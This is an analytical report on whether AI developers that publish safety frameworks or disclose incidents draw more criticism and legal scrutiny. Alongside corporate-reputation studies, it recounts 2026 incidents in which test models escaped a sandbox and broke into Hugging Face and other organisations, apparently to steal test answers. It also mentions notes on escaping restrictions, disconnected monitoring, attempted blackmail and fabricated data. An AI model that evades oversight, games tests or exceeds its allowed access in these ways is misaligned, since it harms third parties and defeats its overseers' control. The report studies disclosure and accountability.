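A later study reached a different conclusion about the worst offenders. David Chandler, Francisco Polidoro and Wei Yang examined 113 major spills by 23 companies between 1985 and 2016. Polidoro said in Texas McCombs' *Why You’re Unlikely to Hear About a Company’s Bad Behavior* that fewer than half of them received any coverage. He said the media were less likely to cover companies with a history of large spills, because another spill was not newsworthy. He thought this penalised companies that performed relatively well "by exposing their errors".

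Luo and colleagues measured bad records by general environmental ratings, while Chandler's team used a company's history of spills. Polidoro also distinguished a company that keeps having accidents from one that regulators keep fining for breaking the rules, because the fines reflect on its character. Both studies found that a fairly good record gives a company little protection when something goes wrong.

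### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues tested why people think worse of someone who preaches against a misdeed and then commits it. They proposed that the preaching sends a false signal, because listeners assume that a person who condemns cheating doesn't cheat. The Association for Psychological Science describes their five experiments in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

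In the first experiment, 619 people read stories about misdeeds such as a runner taking drugs or a student cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. The second experiment found that condemning a misdeed improved someone's reputation more than simply saying "I don't do that". In the third, participants thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who falsely denied doing it.

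The fourth experiment added "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never criticised anyone. In the last experiment, the hypocrite instead confessed to a different, equally serious misdeed, and participants did not forgive the hypocrisy.

The experiments help explain which admissions might protect an AI developer. For example, Anthropic's disclosure that it had left out a training dataset would not excuse dropping its promise to pause. A clear warning that it might abandon the promise should have helped more. Anthropic did reserve the right to revise its policy, but according to Habryka, its staff described the policy as binding, which would have made the warning much less effective.

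A safety framework is mostly a statement about a company's own conduct, so a developer that breaks its framework is closer to the characters who made false claims about themselves than to the hypocrites. People are more likely to feel the extra dislike of hypocrites towards a developer that publicly criticises its rivals for carelessness and is then found to be careless itself.

Participants in the fourth experiment also knew what the silent character had done. Otherwise they would have had nothing to hold against that person. A company that admits its failings can therefore avoid the penalty for hypocrisy and still be worse off than a silent company whose failings nobody has discovered.

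### Cases where a good record helps

Other researchers have found benefits from doing good. Wernicke, in *When Doing Good Garners Bad Press*, found that corporate philanthropy was associated with more positive media coverage at companies that did not overpay their chief executives. IR Magazine's *How to mitigate bad CSR news* describes work by Groening and Kanuri on companies that had good and bad news on the same day. They measured abnormal returns, the changes in share price that overall market movements don't explain. A small amount of news about helping communities or the environment offset the bad news, but investors may see too much of this help as a waste of money.

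*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Brand Sales* (Nickerson, Lowe and colleagues, 2021) studied purchases of consumer brands and found that consumers rewarded companies more for correcting or compensating for their own harms than for gestures meant to cultivate goodwill.

| Study | What the company had done | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and McDonnell | Announced good works | Boycotts | More likely |
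| Breitinger and Bonardi | Joined a sustainability index | Everyday criticism | Slightly more likely |
| Breitinger and Bonardi | Disclosed its carbon footprint | Everyday criticism | No significant effect |
| Luo and colleagues | Earned a high environmental score | Coverage of spills | More than for middling companies, and no kinder |
| Wernicke | Gave to charity | Tone of coverage | More positive, unless the chief executive was overpaid |
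| Groening and Kanuri | Had good news on the same day as bad | Share price | Less damage, within limits |
| Nickerson and colleagues | Reduced its own harms | Sales | Better than for goodwill gestures |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers measured different things. A company could face more boycotts because of its reputation and still sell more products. Its charity work might improve its coverage in an ordinary month but not during an oil spill. Groening and Kanuri's result comes closest to showing that good works reduce the damage from bad news, but it concerns good news that arrived on the same day as the bad, rather than a record the company had already built.

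### Companies that hide their good conduct

For years, IKEA has bought wood from forests certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, but it doesn't advertise this on its boxes or in its catalogue. W. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis use this example in LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence* to introduce the practice of meeting an environmental standard and keeping quiet about it, sometimes called greenhushing.

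In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) searched the reports and press releases of companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index for mentions of their membership. Only 15% of the companies mentioned it in 1999, when the index began, compared with 78% in 2014. Companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or similar trouble were less likely to mention it. Carlos and Lewis concluded that these companies feared accusations of hypocrisy more than they valued praise for their membership.

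The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices was one of them. *Green Hush*, from the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, recounts that the company joined the index in 2002 and promoted its membership for several years. In early 2006 an environmental group sued it over a planned campus in a sensitive watershed near Austin, Texas. The company stayed in the index but did not mention its membership for two years.

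McDonnell and King found that companies in their sample of 221 boycotts responded by making more claims about their good works, especially when the boycott received a lot of media attention. This looks like the opposite reaction, but McDonnell and King described the claims as a way to dilute the criticism while avoiding its subject. For example, a company that activists accuse of polluting can safely talk about its donations to schools, but mentioning an environmental award would invite readers to compare the award with the pollution.

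Greenhushing complicates the economic argument that an audience should treat silence as bad news, since some of these quiet companies had better environmental records than most of their competitors. But their silence hid very little, because the index had already assessed them and anyone who knew its members could tell that they had good records. Mistral or DeepSeek may also do careful safety work without describing it, but no outside body has certified that either does.

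### When more reports mean more searching

A company can also look worse because it searches harder for problems. Meta sends a large share of the reports of child sexual abuse material that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the US, receives from technology companies. US law requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it.

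Meta's total partly reflects how much of this material people share on its large platforms, and partly how hard the company looks for it. A service that made no effort to find abuse could host a great deal and report almost none. Encryption can also reduce the number of reports without making any child safer. As with the car company in Manheim's analogy, the service that searches hardest can look the most dangerous. Hospitals and airlines that encourage staff to report mistakes face the same problem, since a rise in reports may only mean that more of them are speaking up.

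### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The boycott study is most relevant to how AI developers present themselves in general. Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually responsible, and critics judge it partly on that basis, much as activists did with Heinz. One critic said they concentrated on Anthropic because it seemed the most likely to listen, a reason that neither of King and McDonnell's explanations covers.

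A framework that sets out tests and safeguards is less like an announcement about charity than like disclosing a carbon footprint, which did not clearly increase criticism in these studies, or reducing a product's own harms, which consumers rewarded. This is a reason to doubt that publishing a technical plan brings the same penalty as boasting about virtue. However, a system card may report something more striking than a typical carbon footprint, such as a model's attempt to blackmail an engineer.

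The oil studies also don't address failures that a company can hide. Government agencies record major spills whatever the company says, so the studies examined how newspapers treated accidents that outsiders could already learn about. A silent AI developer can keep failures during training secret, and any extra press interest in failures at well-regarded developers would add to the advantage it gains from silence.

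It is also unclear where a silent AI developer would fit in Luo and colleagues' results. Every oil company in that study had an environmental score, but many readers have no opinion of Z.ai's safety record. A failure there might neither surprise them nor confirm what they believed, in which case the press would treat Z.ai like an oil company in the middle of the rankings. If scorecards made its failing grades better known, reporters might take more interest, or they might stop treating its failures as news, as they did with repeat spillers.

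Publishers may receive some of their attention because of their size and nationality. The leading publishers are American companies with famous products, while the four developers without a framework are Chinese or French. In Breitinger and Bonardi's data, American companies received 3,741 of the 8,054 criticisms, French companies 541 and Chinese companies 185, though the sample did not contain equal numbers of companies from each country. With 451 companies, the researchers could try to separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of fame and location. Nine AI developers are too few to do that reliably, so some of the criticism that seems to result from publishing may instead result from being a well-known American company.

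## Allegations and investigations that used developers' own documents

Four leading AI developers had similar accidents in 2026, when models undergoing tests broke into other organisations' computers. Two of the developers disclosed at least their first cases themselves, and the other two confirmed theirs only after reporters had learned of them. These accidents allow a more direct comparison than the studies of oil companies, although there were few of them and their seriousness varied widely. An earlier dispute, over an OpenAI coding model, shows how critics can use a published framework against a developer even when nobody has been hurt.

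### The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was not certain the model had reached that level, but was treating it as High as a precaution because the model had passed all three tests that the company used as warning signs.

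Under the framework, a High rating triggers several protections, and the dispute was about the safeguards against misbehaviour by models that OpenAI uses internally. These safeguards exist because a model that is good at hacking might sabotage research inside the company or copy itself out of the company's systems, if it had a tendency to do such things. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity, and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only when hacking skill occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

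OpenAI had supplied most of the evidence for the allegation. It acknowledged in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every such model needed the safeguards. It also disclosed that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It monitored internal use by checking the model's work only afterwards, which it said would not be an adequate safeguard against these risks.

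Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, collected the replies. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and that neither its substitute tests nor its experts had found long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked an ability that OpenAI had no proper way to measure. It also pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped outside rankings for autonomous work. Those rankings were the main evidence that did not come from OpenAI.

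OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous makes it hard to dismiss the Midas Project's reading as careless. Outsiders also have little reason to trust OpenAI's clarification, because it favoured the company and appeared in the same document that announced the product. But if OpenAI had said nothing about the wording, its critics would have had a weaker case.

The dispute had legal consequences because SB 53, California's transparency law, has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating. Later in the year, the attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI over a different matter,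 the break-in at Hugging Face.

This is the clearest example so far of a published plan making a legal complaint possible. In California, a developer of OpenAI's size can no longer avoid such complaints by publishing nothing, but it can publish a vaguer plan. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

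The Midas Project has made similar charges against Google and xAI. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026, it released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

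xAI publishes little that outsiders can check, yet one exact number was enough to produce an accusation.

### Who revealed the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. California law did not require OpenAI to disclose this. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

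The public's picture of the incident came from three places.

| What the public learned | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| The agent took more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face |
| The agent ran on OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the test | OpenAI |
| The models had also got into four accounts on other services | OpenAI |
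| An agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions | Unnamed sources, through Reuters |
| Someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests | Unnamed sources, through Reuters |

OpenAI might have concealed its part in the attack for a while, though not the attack itself. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, so investigators might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's statement said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, which made the company look more alert than other accounts did. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd before they understood it. Some of the most damaging claims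 about OpenAI's supervision came from leaks.

### Whether the models were "Critical"

Critics based another allegation on OpenAI's framework, in which the company had promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

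Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had met this definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" one of them had. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading but saw room for doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models had exploited might not have been severe enough.

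OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. When it later announced that Astra might be Critical, it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI described the more capable model in the attack as a research prototype that it had never planned to release, and said it had deactivated it after the incident. Astra was not involved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

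Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, and he asked where the safeguards were now. The question is reasonable for the newer models, but their autonomy does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

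### What the state attorneys general relied on

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to stop certain tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

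The attorneys general relied heavily on OpenAI's statement about the incident. OpenAI had explained that its test prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and the attorneys general copied that phrase to define the tests they wanted stopped. They also quoted OpenAI's account of running the test without its usual filters, next to a commentator's paraphrase of this as "no guardrails". They did not mention the Preparedness Framework or the argument over the Critical threshold.

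Other parts of the letter came from Hugging Face's technical report and Reuters' unnamed sources. If those sources had also identified OpenAI as the attacker, the attorneys general could have written much the same letter without the company's help. Because OpenAI was candid, they had precise wording and an admission they did not have to prove.

OpenAI's disclosure did not ensure that officials would describe the incident accurately. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI had said a week earlier that the model was for internal use only.

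California opened its own investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a report by Chase DiFeliciantonio of POLITICO that Bonta was also relying on an agreement OpenAI made the previous year, when it restructured as a for-profit company. OpenAI accepted binding security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety. Its exposure in California therefore comes partly from its unusual corporate history, which has little to do with how much it publishes.

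The disclosure also had adverse political consequences for OpenAI's competitors. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* recounts that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure and cited the incident in support of the bill. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down, whether or not the developers had ever reported an accident. In August, OpenAI called for a stronger version of the California law that it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

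### Similar accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had told Claude that the tests were a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July.

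Irregular also ran tests that led to accidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Because four developers had a similar failure with the same contractor, the differences in what they told the public are easier to see.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Shepparton News reported that The Information, a technology news site, had the story first, citing unnamed sources. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and blamed a mistake by Irregular. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta said it was still investigating and would publish a full account. Meta may have intended to disclose the accident anyway. An earlier story about the company also came from reporters. In March, Landymore described how an internal AI agent had exposed sensitive data to people not authorised to see it.

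Google waited longer to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. It knew about the break-ins by July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said they had not warranted disclosure, because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. In early August, when Google already knew about the break-ins but had not disclosed them, Willison listed the developers whose models had attacked other companies and joked that Gemini needed to catch up.

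| Developer | Accident | How the public learned of it | Reported official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI identified its models | Letter from fifteen states, California investigation, federal subpoena |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Anthropic announced it | Federal subpoena, demands for executives' testimony |
| Meta | One company | The press, then Meta | Not named in the October subpoenas |
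| Google | Three companies, May | Google, after a press inquiry | Not named in the October subpoenas |

Officials have publicly pursued the two developers that came forward in July. News coverage was more even. Osmonbekov's headline described Meta as the third company to "admit" that its agents had gone rogue, while CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* said Meta had "revealed" the accident. Readers could not tell from these words alone that Meta was responding to a leak and Anthropic was not. Osmonbekov also quoted industry analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thought the accidents had eroded trust in leading models generally. This coverage did not treat Anthropic more harshly than Meta, but it did not give Anthropic much credit either.

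All four developers have published safety frameworks, but this does not guarantee that they will volunteer their accidents, and they are hard to classify as either candid or secretive. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The company had not disclosed the attack when outside researchers discovered it. In October, Anthropic described further incidents without naming the websites involved, and the New York Times learned from two sources that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

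In July, KQED warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such failures, and that this did not mean the others had none. It named Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers. Google DeepMind and Meta confirmed accidents within two months.

There is no public report of a comparable break-in by an xAI model. The company's main legal trouble is California's investigation of sexual images that people made with Grok, described in The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Users could see those images, so the state did not need a system card or an incident report to learn about the problem. Staying silent protects a developer much less when the harm comes from a product in public use than when it happens during a private test.

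### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation at the end of September. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a spokesperson said the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations.

Curi (2026) first reported the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's source, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with privacy policies and marketing materials. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to question executives.

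On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, noted that Anthropic was pitching its planned public share sale that day. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

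US law lets the FTC act against both deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company can engage in an unfair practice without having made any statement.

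Suppose that two developers have the same accident because nobody was watching a test. Developer A had told its customers that staff monitored every test as it happened, while Developer B had said nothing about monitoring. The FTC could accuse both of unfairness, but it would have to show harm to consumers, which could be difficult when the direct victim is another technology company. It could also accuse A of deception, using A's public claim as evidence, but it would have no such claim to use against B.

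The difference is smaller if B has advertised its products as safe. The FTC asked for marketing materials, which developers produce whether or not they have a safety framework. A company can also mislead people by omission, for example by praising its safeguards without mentioning that they recently failed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connected the investigation to scrutiny of incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. If the FTC is concerned with those omissions, a fuller account at the time might have protected the companies.

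It is also uncertain whether a technical safety framework counts as a claim to consumers, since few customers read one before subscribing to a chatbot. The FTC might have more success challenging a statement on a product page.

### Public statements as evidence in court

Public statements are convenient for prospective plaintiffs, who can read them without access to the company's files. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office bases its allegations about the company's public statements on personal knowledge and makes all others "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not observed directly. Public statements can include advertisements and interviews as well as safety documents, so a developer would have to keep quiet about much more than its tests to avoid giving plaintiffs such material.

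Anthropic may have had a similar experience in its lawsuit against the Department of War (the US defence department) over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to a blog post by astral100, an AI agent that runs on Claude, a think tank called the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. The brief reportedly quoted a system card in which Claude estimated a 15–20% chance that it was conscious, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive about a 25% chance of AI going disastrously wrong.

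That secondhand account does not establish that Anthropic's disclosures hurt it in court. The brief came from an outside group, not the government, and judges are free to ignore it. The underlying dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and it could have refused without ever publishing a system card.

### Whether size and seriousness explain the attention

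OpenAI and Anthropic might have attracted investigators whatever they had published. Both sell widely used models, and the attack on Hugging Face, a company many software developers depend on, lasted for days. Regulators could see why that mattered without a safety framework. The severity of the attack probably explains most of the difference between OpenAI's treatment and Meta's.

It is less convincing as an explanation of the difference between Anthropic and Google. Each had models that broke into three organisations during tests involving Irregular, and Google is a far larger company. Anthropic announced its accidents in July and received a subpoena in October, while Google said nothing publicly until September and was not named alongside Anthropic.

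The two cases still differed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it. Google's models reportedly stopped as soon as they recognised a real target. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the federal government, but this does not show that the fight influenced the FTC.

A simpler explanation is timing. When the FTC began its investigation in the summer, it could read about Anthropic's accidents on Anthropic's website, but Google had not yet admitted to any. Google's silence could have kept it out of the early stages even if the FTC had no bias against companies that disclose. The agency has not publicly identified everyone who received its later demands. If Google and Meta are among them, their silence may have delayed the FTC's scrutiny by only a few months.

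## Whether criticism makes developers publish less

Other developers might conclude from these cases that admitting an accident early brings investigators sooner, just as Goldman expected the backlash against the Claude Opus 4 system card to make developers say less. If criticism does have this effect, people who want more openness have a reason to withhold some of their criticism, and governments have a reason to require publication instead of relying on developers to publish voluntarily.

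Whether criticism makes developers publish less depends on what they are criticized for. A developer criticized for the contents of a report may put less in the next one, but a developer criticized for releasing a model without a report may decide to write one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began in 2023, is the longest-running record of what AI developers publish. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. Each edition of the index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Only some of the indicators concern safety. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has published enough information.

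A company that withholds information usually gets no point for it, even if it explains why. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic gets no point for training data size because it said only that the information was proprietary. A company can still earn some points without disclosing the information, for instance by showing that a contract forbids it to disclose what it pays for data.

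*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) graded ten companies, which scored 37 on average. The average rose to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) and fell to 41 in 2025. Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
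| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies graded | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among these six in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Some companies that joined the Index later scored below Meta's 31. Mistral fell from 55 in 2024 to 18, and xAI scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32.

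OpenAI discloses more about risks than about how it builds its models, which is not what would be expected if bad publicity about risks had made it secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives OpenAI no points for describing its computing power, the make-up of its training data or the basic design of its model. But OpenAI met 60% of the indicators on risk and 80% of those on safeguards built into the model, compared with averages of 32% and 37% across all thirteen companies. Anthropic had the same two scores and disclosed almost as little about how it built its model. Both companies published much of the information a journalist could use, while withholding details that could help a competitor. Meta's scores are more consistent with bad publicity causing secrecy, since it met only 20% of the indicators on risk and none on safeguards, but it had also become less open about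 almost everything else.

### How changes in method affect the scores

Companies cut back on disclosure less than the drop from 58 to 41 suggests. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to file reports, which could include information the companies had never published. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score, which was most of that year's rise.

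For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest. They also made several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with almost any clear description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that had not filed their own, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. These scored about half as much on average as the reports that companies wrote for themselves, partly because outsiders cannot find everything a company knows. Anthropic's score may therefore have fallen five points because the researchers wrote its report.

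Companies could also be refusing to take part to avoid criticism. Cohere and Inflection received grades in 2023 but declined to file reports in 2024, so they received no grade that year. Microsoft took part in 2024 but not in 2025. The excuses the researchers heard in 2025 included being too busy and not being an AI developer, but they do not name the companies that gave them. None of the excuses was about bad publicity, but a company worried about a low score would be unlikely to admit it.

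Comparing a company's disclosures on the same subject across years gives clearer evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta described the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. OpenAI disclosed much less about how it enforces its usage rules in the system card for o3 than in the one for GPT-4.

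These companies did publish less, but criticism is not an obvious reason for most of the cuts. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, though naming it had caused little embarrassment. Mistral lost many of its points after it switched its main model from one that anyone could download to one kept on its own servers, which is a change of business strategy.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

In the spring of 2025, three developers delayed or omitted whole documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but never published a longer technical report.

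Google said it waited to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had labelled the first release experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model. Meta does not seem to have given a reason. Neither Google nor OpenAI said that the reaction to an earlier report had discouraged it from publishing one.

Critics objected after each omission, so their objections cannot have caused it. In Google's case, the objections may have helped to end it. Stanford HAI recounts that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly promised to release such documents. Google eventually published both a card and a technical report. Goldman's complaint about the card suggests that such pressure may get a document published without ensuring that it is good.

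Haste is a simpler explanation for the omissions. Tests and reports take time, and a company trying to release a model before its rivals do may put off the paperwork. But haste would not explain why Meta still had no technical report for Llama 4 in December.

### Clauses that depend on rivals' safeguards

A developer can also keep publishing its framework while promising less in it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen safety frameworks and found that at least six companies considered competitors' models when assessing their own. Such a company might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

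Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 of the policy has since replaced these terms.

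The clause OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did. It removed that sentence in September but kept some softer wording. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so a similar release by a rival could make Meta's model count as less dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which might include other companies' models.

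Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. A terrorist may not know about the less protected model, or may get further by using two models together. If a model gives harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other companies sell. And small increases in risk add up if every company accepts one because its rivals have.

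The wording and dates of the clauses suggest that companies were responding to competition. All six companies had adopted their clauses before the reaction to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But such a clause can also help a company answer criticism, because a company that relaxes its safeguards under a published exception can say it is following its own rules.

That protection has limits. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, which would attract the criticism it might hope to avoid. Williams and colleagues also warn of legal liability. A company that recognised a danger, guarded against it and later removed the safeguards would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A developer that never published an assessment of the danger has left less evidence of what it knew.

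OpenAI's clause is also harder to use when a competitor does not describe its safeguards. OpenAI can test a model that DeepSeek has made available for download, but it cannot easily confirm what undisclosed safeguards a competitor applies on its own servers.

### Developers that published more after criticism

By September 2026, the attorneys general's letter had given OpenAI good reason to think officials would use its admissions against it. The company nevertheless published six more incidents, and it was apparently not trying to avoid quotable admissions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the cases included fabricated data, and OpenAI volunteered that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

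The new procedure that Fried and Sabin described also commits OpenAI to deadlines that outsiders can check. These deadlines are as exact as Anthropic's old three-month interval between tests, and as easy to miss. The procedure covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. But the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a complex case, for which OpenAI set no such deadline.

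OpenAI would have faced scrutiny whether or not it published. Outside researchers had just exposed its agents' use of a German wiki, and California was already investigating the company. OpenAI may have wanted to disclose the remaining incidents before somebody else did. Its decision to publish is therefore better evidence that criticizing secrecy encourages disclosure than that criticizing published reports doesn't discourage it. The coverage was also fairly mild. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more closely* (2026) included the company's promise as well as the bad news.

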